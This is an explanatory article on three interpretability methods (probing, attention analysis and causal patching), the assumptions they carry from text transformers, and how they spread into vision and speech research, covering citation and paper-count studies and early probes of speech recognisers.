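# How interpretability methods spread across machine learning and what was lost on the way

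## The three methods and what they assume about a model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Probing, attention analysis and causal patching are three of its standard methods. Researchers developed much of the current practice while studying language models, especially transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have since applied the same methods to networks that process images, speech, search results and game screens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists transferring such techniques beyond language transformers as one of the field's open problems.

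### Inside a transformer

A neural network passes its input, represented as numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights fixed during training, then applies a simple nonlinear function. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. They change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

A language model first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, so a sentence of ten tokens enters the first layer as ten vectors. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, then a small network, the multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position independently. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score for every entry in the vocabulary.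 The softmax function converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

A transformer layer does not replace the vectors it receives. It adds to them. If x(l) stands for the vectors as they enter layer l, and f for everything that layer computes from them, then

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

The function f is different in every layer. The vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This vector is called the residual stream, and each position has its own. The description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares each stream to an addressable memory, in which one component writes information to some part and a later component reads that part.

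### Probing

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some property of the input. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and observed that classes became steadily easier to separate linearly at deeper layers.

Suppose the property is part of speech. The researcher takes sentences whose words annotators have labeled as nouns, verbs and so on, runs them through the network with its weights frozen, and stores the vector h for each word at one chosen layer. The researcher then trains the probe, softmax(Wh + b), to predict each word's label from h, learning only W and b, and tests it on new sentences. Researchers usually repeat this for each layer to see where the property is easiest to recover.

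A high probe score means that the property can be recovered from the activations, but not necessarily that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Amnesic probing is one way to test for use. The researcher subtracts the part of the activation vector h that lies along the probe's direction w, leaving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and checks whether the network's output gets worse. If it does, the information mattered. If it does not, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

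A more basic worry is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Their remedy, the control task, gives every word type a random tag from the same set of 45 and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a simple example of what the control is meant to catch, which is that a probe may label "walk" a verb merely because it has learned that the vector for "walk" goes with that tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

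Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates the large transformers.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score nearly the same on real tags, but the large one could memorise arbitrary labels almost as well as it learned the real tags, so its score of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. The control can also reverse a finding. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

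Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), objected that control tasks do not look much like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged the premise that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, showing that the same random-label task became much harder when the activations came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore also depends on the representation, and subtracting it removes something other than the probe's own capacity.

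The second common probe control is an untrained network. The researcher builds the same architecture with random weights and trains an identical probe on its activations. This probe can score well because random weights don't necessarily destroy the information in the input. Only the amount by which a probe on the trained network exceeds that score may reflect something the network learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, that many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones because they lacked proper experimental design.

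Saphra and Wiegreffe also place the logit lens in the probing family, though it involves no training. It applies a language model's final matrix to a vector from the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranked list of words. For example, given the sequence A B C A B, a twelve-layer model's list might first include C in the top twenty at layer 6 and rank it first only at the end. Like a probe, the lens shows what someone can decode from a vector, but not what the model does with it.

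### Attention analysis

Attention is the only step in a standard transformer that carries information from one position to another, and it leaves behind a table of how much went where. Each attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update position t, it takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at each position t′, divides by the square root of the key's length d, and applies softmax along the row:

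A = softmax(QᵀK / √d)

A is the attention weight matrix, with one row and one column per token. The entry in row t and column t′ is the weight that position t gives to position t′, and every row adds up to 1. For example, in the sentence "the cat sat", the scaled scores in the row for "sat" might be 0 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sat" itself. Softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the three value vectors, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "sat".

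Attention analysis means saving these matrices and looking for patterns in them. A researcher might draw one as an attention map, average a head's weights over thousands of sentences, or check whether its largest weights follow a known relation, such as that between a verb and its object. The method needs no labels to get started and no extra training, which is surely part of why it became popular. But there are many maps to examine, since a model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 for a single sentence. The method had early successes. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe 2019 work that found both correlational and causal links between attention and syntax in BERT, a widely studied transformer from Google.

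The attention weight measures how much of a value vector the head mixed in, but not what that vector contained or whether any later layer used it. By the middle of the network, the vector at "cat" also contains information from other positions, so a large weight on it may have little to do with that word. Attention rollout, which combines the maps of successive layers, is meant to correct for this mixing, but researchers still dispute whether attention weights explain outputs at all. Many maps are also hard to read because the weight is spread thinly over nearly every token. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which fine-tuning forced heads to attend only to specific tokens and performance stayed close to the original, which suggests that much of the usual pattern is redundant.

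### Causal patching

Causal patching, which also goes by the names activation patching and causal tracing, replaces an activation in one run of the network with the activation from another run and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. In the clean run the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right continuation is "Paris". The researcher stores the activations.
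2. In the corrupted run it processes "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome".
3. In the patched run it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place, say one layer's output at the last token of the name, the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower. The rest of the computation proceeds from there as normal.

If "Paris" becomes likelier in the third run, the overwritten activation carried information that the model uses to name the city. To put a number on it, researchers often take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each run and compute a recovery score:

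recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the score is (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5, so that single replacement restored half of the gap. A score of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full clean result. Repeating the procedure for every layer, position or attention head maps where in the network the relevant information is.

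Although the score looks like a percentage, it can go above 1 or below 0. With the same clean and corrupted values, a patched difference of 4 gives 1.25, and one of −2 gives −0.25. Barez and colleagues also warn about a denominator near zero, which occurs when the model barely distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one. A trivial change in output then produces a very large score.

The choice of output measure also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda found that tracking only the probability of the right answer can miss components that lower it, so they recommend the logit difference. Replacing components one at a time also may not show the whole mechanism. In one of their tests, the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier researchers had already identified the heads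 responsible, but replacing one head's output at a time missed important members of that group, including some of the heads that copy the right name to the output.

### Six assumptions

These procedures can be run on any neural network, not just language models. A researcher can train a probe on any activations and overwrite any vector. But the meaning of the results depends on conditions that text transformers meet fairly well, so papers on language models seldom need to state them.

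1. *Inputs come in discrete units that a person can name.* A tokeniser guarantees the discrete part. Every row and column of an attention map has a printed label, and an annotator can tag every word that a probe will see. The naming is less reliable. A word such as "photoperiodism" may break into several tokens, and Barez and colleagues note that someone who sees only "photo" cannot tell which concept is in play. Labels also go stale with depth. In a two-layer transformer without multilayer perceptrons, Elhage and colleagues found a head that copies information about each token into the next position, after which the vector in that next column partly describes its neighbour.

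2. *Positions in two inputs correspond.* Causal patching moves a vector from the fourth position of one run, say, to the fourth position of another, and this is only informative if the two positions play the same part. Millière and Buckner's example meets the condition neatly: "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is" differ in one slot and agree everywhere else. But experimenters have to engineer this. Zhang and Nanda swap words only for others that take up the same number of tokens, and their test with John and Mary uses names that are a single token long. Two sentences picked at random from a newspaper would hardly ever line up.

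3. *Layers write into one shared additive state.* The standard transformer satisfies this by construction, since the update rule is simply how engineers build it. That later layers pick up what earlier ones wrote is an empirical claim, and *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study of two language models, supports it with evidence of features that one layer writes into a small subspace of the residual stream and a later layer reads out. The rule does simplify. It leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues treat as roughly linear for any fixed input. The terms of the sum also depend on one another, so a change to an early one alters all that follow. Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each activation to a few of many small networks, make this worse: overwriting one activation can change the routing further up, and the measured effect then combines the new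 information with the new route.

4. *Intermediate vectors can be read with the output vocabulary.* This is what the logit lens needs. It is plausible in a language model because the final matrix reads the same stream that every earlier layer has been adding to, and because the output is itself made of words. It is also the assumption that text models meet least dependably. Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They blame representational drift, meaning that the same feature can take a different form at different depths. Their tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer before it applies the final matrix. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, uses the average effect of a layer's activations on the final layer.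 Even so, Barez and colleagues report, its words are informative only between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

5. *Matched pairs exist and look like normal inputs.* A matched pair is two inputs that differ only in the property under study and line up position by position. Language supplies them cheaply, because exchanging one name for another usually leaves a perfectly ordinary sentence. The supply is still limited. For factual questions Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs, and GPT-2 XL, the largest version of that model, answered just 49% of the prompts correctly. "Only" is also a generous word in the definition: the Colosseum differs from the Eiffel Tower in age, shape and purpose as well as in city. Where no replacement is available, some researchers add random noise to the clean input instead, at the risk of feeding the model something unlike anything it met in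 training.

6. *A probe's score reflects learning and not the input alone.* With text there is at least room for this to be true. The spelling of "love" does not settle whether it is a noun or a verb, so a network that has learned to use context has something to contribute beyond the word itself. For many other words the spelling does settle it, which is why a probe can get far by memorising, and why the strong showing of random embeddings was such an embarrassment. The control task, for its part, presupposes the first assumption in this list. It assigns a random label to each word type, and Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can learn those labels only for types that occur in both the training and the test data. Photographs and recordings have no ready-made vocabulary of recurring types. Anyone who wants the same control for them must first decide what counts as the same input.

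### Four verdicts

When a method moves to a new field, each assumption it relies on there gets one of four verdicts. An assumption *held when tested* if someone ran a check in the new field that it could have failed, and it passed. It *failed when tested* if it did not pass such a check. It was *adapted to the new field* if researchers changed the method or the inputs so that the assumption, or a weaker version of it, would hold. It was *not tested* if researchers used the method and reported results without such a check.

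The fourth assumption has already failed for a text model. The logit lens had seemed to work on other language models, but it broke down when Belrose and colleagues tried it on BLOOM, and they adapted it into the tuned lens in response. A successful test of a method therefore applies only to the models tested and perhaps their close relatives.

An untested assumption may still be true. A vision network may well have a residual stream that behaves just like a language model's, and a probe without a control may be detecting something the network did learn. But until someone tests the assumption, any conclusion that relies on it remains conditional.

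## What citations and venues show about the spread

The six assumptions suit text, but several of the methods that depend on them began in work on images, or in work on images and text at about the same time. Publication records are fairly good evidence of who could have learned from whom, but poor evidence of whether a borrower tested anything. The totals also vary widely with the choice of venue and search term.

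### The direction of travel

Alain and Bengio tried their linear probes in 2016 on image classifiers, including Inception v3 and ResNet-50. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were already training classifiers that year on the hidden states of translation and sentence models to look for syntax. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes probing simply as derived from NLP, which fits the later literature better than the earliest work. Most of the argument about probe controls took place in NLP. A vision researcher who takes up probing now is returning to a method used early in vision, with controls borrowed from language researchers.

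Saliency maps spread from vision to text. A saliency map is a heatmap of how strongly each part of the input affects the output. For an image classifier, the common method colours each pixel by the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to that pixel, which measures how much a small change in the pixel would change the score. Simonyan and colleagues described this method in 2014, and by 2016 NLP researchers were borrowing the idea to score words, though they always relied more on probing, single neurons and attention maps. Attention maps came from language research. Bahdanau and colleagues built attention into a recurrent translation model in 2015, and people read the attention weights as explanations before the transformer existed.

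Circuit analysis spread from vision models to language models and later returned to vision. A circuit is a group of connected components inside a network that together perform a task. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI published a series of posts that traced circuits in an image classifier, showing for instance how curve detectors feed neurons that detect more complex shapes. Olah called the approach mechanistic interpretability, mainly to set it apart from saliency maps, which had a poor reputation by then. He later recalled a senior colleague at Google Brain declaring that "all interpretability is bullshit". Adebayo and colleagues had shown in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some saliency maps hardly change when the experimenter randomises the network's weights.

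Some of the team moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that studying internal mechanisms was a real departure in vision, but in language it continued what an existing community had been doing for years. Members of that community complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing probing and overlooking about five years of earlier work. Popular guides for newcomers often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe have roots in NLP themselves and sort papers into the two camps by the authors' networks and background, so someone from the other camp might draw the line elsewhere, though the dates are easier to check.

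Researchers have since returned to studying circuits in image models. *Principled Interpretability in Vision Models*, a 2026 tutorial at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, covers analysis from single neurons up to circuits and describes the field as "fragmented", with no standard way to evaluate results. Gradients also came back into use. By 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability were using them to approximate causal patching with less compute, even though Olah had named the field to distinguish it from saliency methods.

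Vision often came first because for years it was the default subject of machine learning. For the essay *Against Monodomainism* (2021), Saphra used Google Scholar to search the papers of the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The search found 541 papers that cited the vision conference CVPR and 169 that cited the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) or its sister conferences. The gap was wider for datasets. MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, appeared in 264 papers, while two standard small text corpora appeared in 16 between them. The search covered ICML papers on every topic, so it shows which field machine learning researchers drew on in general, not which one interpretability researchers drew on.

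That was the imbalance in 2020. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sorted 80,814 papers from five large conferences by topic. CVPR had no papers on large language models before 2020, but in 2025 alone it had about 70 on models that combine vision and language. A shared architecture makes it easier for ideas to move between the two fields. According to *Should attention be all we need?* (2022), NLP papers once required training in computational linguistics, and vision researchers now feel they can read them without it because both fields use transformers. The evidence for this is informal, mostly blog posts, press releases and journalism. If this is right, it may also help explain why researchers carry assumptions from one field to another without examining them, because someone who already knows every equation in a paper has less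 reason to ask which of its assumptions came from work on text.

### Citations within NLP

The most detailed citation study of interpretability covers only one field, NLP. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) started with every paper published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. They added the works those papers cite and the later works that cite them, for a graph of 185,384 papers. Both conferences have had a track for interpretability and analysis since 2020. The track grew from 90 papers that year to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed throughout that period.

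For papers from other venues, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. Its overall F1 score, which accounts for both missed papers and false alarms, was only 0.61. When it only had to separate interpretability papers from the rest, its accuracy was 78.1% and 87.8% on two sets of labeled papers. Some of the apparent errors are probably reasonable alternatives, because tracks overlap.

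Mosbach and colleagues found that most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the interpretability track, though the track was not unusual in this respect. Its position in the citation graph was more distinctive. The track had the second highest median betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a paper lies on the shortest path between two other papers, behind only the track for large language models. Interpretability papers therefore connect parts of NLP that otherwise cite each other less directly.

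In a survey of 138 people in the field, 61% did not work on interpretability. Of that group, 60% said interpretability research gave them ideas for their own work. Of all respondents, 47% called interpretability somewhat important to multimodal learning, the subfield closest to vision. PhD students made up 41.3% of the sample, and people who dislike interpretability may not have answered.

All of this concerns influence within NLP. The researchers treated effects on other fields as out of scope, and their starting set leaves out ICML, the other general machine learning conferences, and the blogs and forums where much mechanistic work first appeared. Papers are labelled by NLP conference track, so a paper from a vision conference gets whichever track its abstract most resembles, or "Other". The graph can show probing results reaching machine translation but was not designed to track their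 spread to image segmentation.

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) maps citations across fields using 5,199 papers collected up to the end of 2022, but its fields are whole sciences. Explainability papers in computer science cite those in psychology more often than the reverse, while those in medicine mostly cite computer science. Language, vision, speech, search and reinforcement learning all count as computer science, so the map doesn't show citations between them. The collection also favors some methods, since its search terms included "saliency" and "feature attribution" but neither "probing" nor "attention". Of the ten computer science papers that explainability researchers in computer science cited most, several concern image classifiers, and none is a probing, attention or patching paper.

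No published study appears to measure citations between all these subfields. Claims about the overall flow from language to the other fields therefore rest on histories, paper counts and individual reference lists.

### Papers by field

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared fields by counting papers instead of citations. They took two recent editions each of ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, the three large general machine learning conferences, from 2023 to ICLR 2025. They kept papers whose abstracts contained "interpretability", "explainability" or the matching adjectives. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining models, which left 617, and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. Based on those answers, 46% of the papers demonstrated a use in computer vision, 26% in language and less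 than 1% in speech.

As the questions were worded, models that handle both images and text counted as vision, and the language question covered only "pure" language tasks. The speech question mentioned only speech recognition, so a paper on music or a speaker's emotions would have counted as a "no". The reported fractions are consistent with about three speech papers in total.

The researchers checked the labels by answering 25 randomly chosen pairs of paper and question by hand. Their answers matched the model's on 22 of them (88%). With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 96%, and each question was checked only about once on average. The gap between 46% and 26% is wide enough that a fair amount of mislabelling would not erase it. The speech figure is less reliable, since three overlooked papers would double it.

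Applying the same procedure to CVPR and ACL in 2025 produced a clearer contrast between vision and language.

| Share of interpretability papers (%) | Three machine learning conferences | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 7.7 | 26.8 |
| Mainly feature attribution or saliency | 18 | 23.1 | 8.9 |
| Mainly concept-based, including sparse autoencoders | 31 | 42.3 | 25.0 |
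| Shows a use in speech recognition | under 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the history would suggest, saliency is still more common in vision and mechanistic work in language, but the samples are small. Moshkovitz and colleagues identified 79 relevant papers at CVPR and 108 at ACL. The percentages in the mechanistic row match 2 of 26 papers at CVPR and 15 of 56 at ACL, which suggests that the percentages are based on only part of those sets. Two more mechanistic papers at CVPR would have doubled its share. A paper also counted as mechanistic only if it was *primarily* about mechanistic interpretability, so a vision paper with a single patching experiment would not count.

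The share of mechanistic papers rose from one edition to the next at all three general conferences. At ICML it rose from 7.9% to 17.3% in a year, while the share of papers with a language application rose from 10.5% to 32.1%.

Speech is nearly absent mostly because the researchers did not include any speech conferences in their count. Interspeech, one of the largest, invited papers for a special session on interpretability in audio and speech at its 2025 meeting. The call's topics include probing intermediate representations, causal inference, intervention analysis and adapting techniques from other modalities. The call gives no number of papers, so it cannot be used to correct the figure of under 1%, but a field with almost no interpretability research would hardly need a session on it.

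The same meeting offered a tutorial on interpretability techniques for speech models. Judging by the list of presenters in Interspeech's *Accepted Tutorials* (2025), methods also spread through people who change fields or work in two, a route that citation counts miss. One of the eight presenters, Willem Zuidema, had co-written the 2020 paper that introduced attention rollout for text transformers. Another, Grzegorz Chrupała, had co-written the report on the first BlackboxNLP workshop, the main gathering for interpretability in NLP. Researchers like these bring the objections to a method along with the method itself, because they were present when it was debated.

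### How search terms change the totals

Estimates of how much mechanistic work exists run from five papers in a single year to 13,000 over all years, largely because researchers search for different things. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, a narrow search phrase leaves out papers that do the work without using the name, which they call exclusion, while a broad one brings in unrelated papers, because biologists, physicists and engineers also look for mechanisms. In the medical database PubMed, they mostly found unrelated studies, such as one on glioblastoma, a brain cancer.

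They chose Scopus, a database that includes preprints, and searched it for "mechanistic interpretability", first alone and then with "machine learning". Both searches show growth since 2020, but the totals differ, which they attribute to unrelated papers. In Web of Science, a more selective database, "mechanistic interpretability" alone gave 23 publications for 2024. Searching instead for "mechanistic interpretation" with "machine learning" gave five.

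Khanbayov and Kurban instead used software that extracted key phrases from each paper's title and author keywords, then merged near-synonyms into standard topic labels. It labelled 13 papers from 2023 "mechanistic interpretability", 27 from 2024 and 100 from 2025, across three of the five conferences. The Scopus search shows a subject growing since 2020, but the topic study found few papers under this label before 2023, after which the number grew rapidly.

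*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 13,000 "studies on AI mechanisms" as background knowledge for a system of AI agents that does interpretability research.

| Count | What qualified | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, Web of Science | "Mechanistic interpretation" and "machine learning" | 5 in 2024 |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, Web of Science | "Mechanistic interpretability" | 23 in 2024 |
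| Khanbayov and Kurban, five conferences | A topic label from title and keywords | 27 in 2024, 100 in 2025 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, six conference editions | A language model's judgement of the paper's main subject | More than 100, 2023 to 2025 |
| Wang and colleagues | Any study of AI mechanisms | 13,000, all years |

The rows cover different periods and venues, so they are not strictly comparable. Even within one dataset, the choice of label greatly affects the count. Khanbayov and Kurban found 3,720 papers in 2025 with "language model" somewhere in their key phrases, but only about 1,296 under the standard label "large language models".

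The counts consistently show that mechanistic work is growing quickly. They are less useful for comparing fields, because fields use different terms for the same methods. A vision paper that uses a probe may describe it in terms of concepts or attribution, while a speech paper may call it analysing representations. Khanbayov and Kurban warn that terminology varies systematically between conferences, and they left out workshops, where new topics often appear first. None of these counts measures probing, attention analysis or causal patching separately.

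### Software as a route

A researcher can also pick up a method by installing software that implements it. TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying language models, gives a standard name to each important activation in a transformer, such as the attention weights in layer 3 or the residual stream after layer 5. A user can save any of these activations during one run and overwrite the same activation in another with a few lines of code, which is all that causal patching mechanically requires. Developers have since used the library's conventions in toolkits for other fields, including Prisma for vision transformers and MechIR for search ranking models.

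A library that applies the same method to many models saves work and lets people compare results across models. It also makes it easier to skip checking whether the method fits. The library stores activations in an array with one axis for the position in the sequence. A position is a token in a language model and usually an image patch in a vision transformer. Code that copies position 4 from one run into position 4 of another runs in both cases. But with two photographs, position 4 may hold an ear in one and a patch of lawn in the other, and the program will still return a recovery score.

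There is some evidence that people choose methods for convenience. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on a recent project and let them give several reasons for their choice. The most common reasons were ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%) and popularity (47.1%). Only 29.4% mentioned backing by rigorous research. Of all respondents, 23.5% had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and most of these respondents expected the explanations to be correct because they matched expectations.

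That fits the idea that software spreads methods faster than controls, but does not establish it for the methods at issue here. About 71% of the respondents used feature attribution, the family that includes saliency maps, and four people (11.8%) used mechanistic interpretability. The survey also did not track whether anyone had moved a tool between fields.

AI agents now make some of the choices about which methods to use. Wang and colleagues gave their agents a library of 32 methods for mechanistic analysis, intervention and validation, which the agents use to design and run their own experiments. Their case studies include language models, an image generator and scientific models used in biology. A separate agent checks whether a supported conclusion holds when the method, dataset or model changes, a check that many researchers who borrow interpretability methods don't make. Such a system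 can run a control every time if it is in the library, but if nobody thought to include it, it is easy to miss in every field where the system is used.

### What a citation can prove

A citation shows that an author knew of an earlier work, or at least chose to list it, by the time the citing paper was published. If a 2024 paper on image models cites a 2019 paper on language probes, the earlier work had reached someone writing about image models by 2024. The citation does not show that the author used the method, used it correctly or read past the abstract. A missing citation does not prove that the author was unaware of the method, since the author may have learned it from a colleague, a tutorial or a library's documentation.

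Semantic Scholar, the database behind Mosbach and colleagues' citation graph, labels citations by their apparent purpose. By these labels, other papers cite influential interpretability work most often as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results. Highly cited papers on other subjects, many of which introduced datasets or models, are cited mostly for their methods. Interpretability work can still influence research outside the area. Of 456 outside papers that the database marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed new methods. But a raw citation count combines these citations with passing mentions, and it counts a citation that disputes a result the same as one that relies on it.

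Citations also misplace credit. Neel Nanda's widely read guide attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, while Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Vig and colleagues and one by Geiger and colleagues. If a vision paper cites only the 2022 work, readers can see which route the method took but will misjudge its age. Databases also have patchy records of work published outside journals and conferences, so they undercount the literature from which many recent borrowers learned. The logit lens first appeared in a blog post, and until mid-2023 most research from the mechanistic community circulated on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops.

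Citation totals can also make the exchange between two fields look broader than it is, since much of a large total may come from one famous paper. Jacovi found that when explainability papers in computer science cite law, 44.4% of the citations go to a single article, *Accountable Algorithms*. The next most cited legal work receives 7.4%.

### Three questions for a borrowing paper

Reading individual papers gives a better answer than counting them. For a paper that takes a method into a new field, most of what matters is whether it cites the method's origin and its critics, and whether it includes the control those critics asked for.

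The relevant critics differ by method. The best-known critics of attention analysis are Jain and Wallace, who reported in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that very different attention weights could often yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*, so a paper can cite either side of the dispute.

| Method | Origin | Critics | Control |
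|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Alain and Bengio | Hewitt and Liang | Random labels, or an untrained network |
| Attention analysis | Bahdanau and colleagues | Jain and Wallace | Change the attention weights and see whether the output changes |
| Saliency maps | Simonyan and colleagues | Adebayo and colleagues | Randomise the network's weights and see whether the map changes |
| Causal patching | Vig and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues | Zhang and Nanda | Use matched pairs instead of noise, and compare output measures |
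| Logit lens | The 2020 blog post | Belrose and colleagues | Compare with a lens fitted to each layer |

These are reference points, and other answers are also acceptable. A paper that cites a later critic who makes the same objection has still engaged with the objection.

The three answers can disagree. Imagine a paper that trains probes on a speech model to detect the speaker's accent. It cites Alain and Bengio in the introduction and Hewitt and Liang under related work, then reports accuracy for each layer without comparing it to results from random labels or an untrained network. A citation graph would show that the critics' work had reached speech research, but the assumption that the score reflects learning would be marked *not tested*. Now imagine a second paper that cites none of this literature but includes an untrained network as a baseline. Because it tests the assumption, the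 verdict is *held* or *failed* despite the missing citations.

So only the control affects the verdict on an assumption. The two citation questions help explain why a control is missing. If a paper cites the origin without the critics, its authors may never have seen the objections. If it cites both but omits the control, they knew of the problem and perhaps thought the control was too much work, or could not see how to carry it over. Few people have read a large number of a field's papers this closely. One exception is an audit of 90 reinforcement learning papers on saliency maps.

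A control can be hard to apply in a new field. Random labels need recurring word types, which recordings lack, since even one person saying "seven" twice produces two different waveforms. A researcher could assign the labels to transcribed words or speech sounds instead, but would have to justify either adaptation. Comparing against an untrained network is easier because any architecture can start from random weights, so a paper in any of these fields that reports probe scores without that comparison omits an available control.

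## Probes in speech models

Speech does not come divided into tokens, so a researcher probing a speech network must first decide which stretch of sound each label belongs to. That decision affects the probe's score and can determine whether the probe can tell a trained network from an untrained one.

### Frames, alignment and pooling

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for every second of speech. A speech network divides the recording into short slices called frames and computes one vector for each. In DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser from Baidu, a frame lasts 20 milliseconds and a new one begins every 10, so neighbouring frames overlap. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two widely used networks that train on unlabelled recordings, produce one vector every 20 milliseconds.

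These vectors take the place of tokens, but each covers a single frame, which is much shorter than a word. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) tested networks on a set of Dutch words averaging 434 milliseconds and 4.85 speech sounds. At 20 milliseconds per frame, that is about 22 frames per word and 4.5 per sound.

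Linguists distinguish phones, the sounds people produce, from phonemes, the sound categories that distinguish words. The p in "pin" comes with a puff of air and the p in "spin" does not, so they are two phones, but they belong to one English phoneme. Many studies use the terms loosely, and *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier work for neglecting the difference.

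To attach labels to frames, a researcher needs to know when each sound starts and ends. For TIMIT, a corpus of American English sentences, annotators marked these times by hand. For most other recordings, researchers use forced alignment, in which software estimates the times from the recording and its transcript. Alignment errors give some frames the wrong label.

The researcher must also choose which frames to give the probe, and the label often determines the choice. Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, predicted phones from single frames, but averaged all the frames of an utterance to predict the speaker, who stays the same throughout. Averaging is the simplest form of pooling, which turns several frames into one vector. For words and syllables, most researchers average the frames between the start and the end. Averaging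 discards order, though, and "tap" and "pat" differ only in the order of their sounds.

Some properties are so clear in the sound that a probe can detect them in almost any layer of a speech model. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) describes linear probes that distinguish two Mandarin tones using activations averaged over each syllable. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but the probes reached 82% in the convolutional layers, which are closest to the waveform, and up to 99% in higher layers. Most of the information the probes need is therefore available before the network has done much processing.

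### The first phoneme probes

In *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Belinkov and Glass (2017) trained a probe on every layer of DeepSpeech2. The network turns speech into letters through two convolutional layers, which combine each frame with its neighbours, and seven recurrent layers, which pass information from frame to frame. Belinkov had co-written a probing study of translation models the same year.

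The probe, a classifier with one hidden layer of 500 units, predicted which of 60 phones was spoken in each frame of TIMIT. On the best recurrent layer its accuracy was 33.67%, compared with 7.25% for always guessing "s", the most common phone. Giving the probe a window of neighbouring frames added 10 to 15 percentage points. But the probe also did fairly well on the raw spectrum of the sound. Its accuracy rose at the first convolutional layer, then fell sharply at the second.

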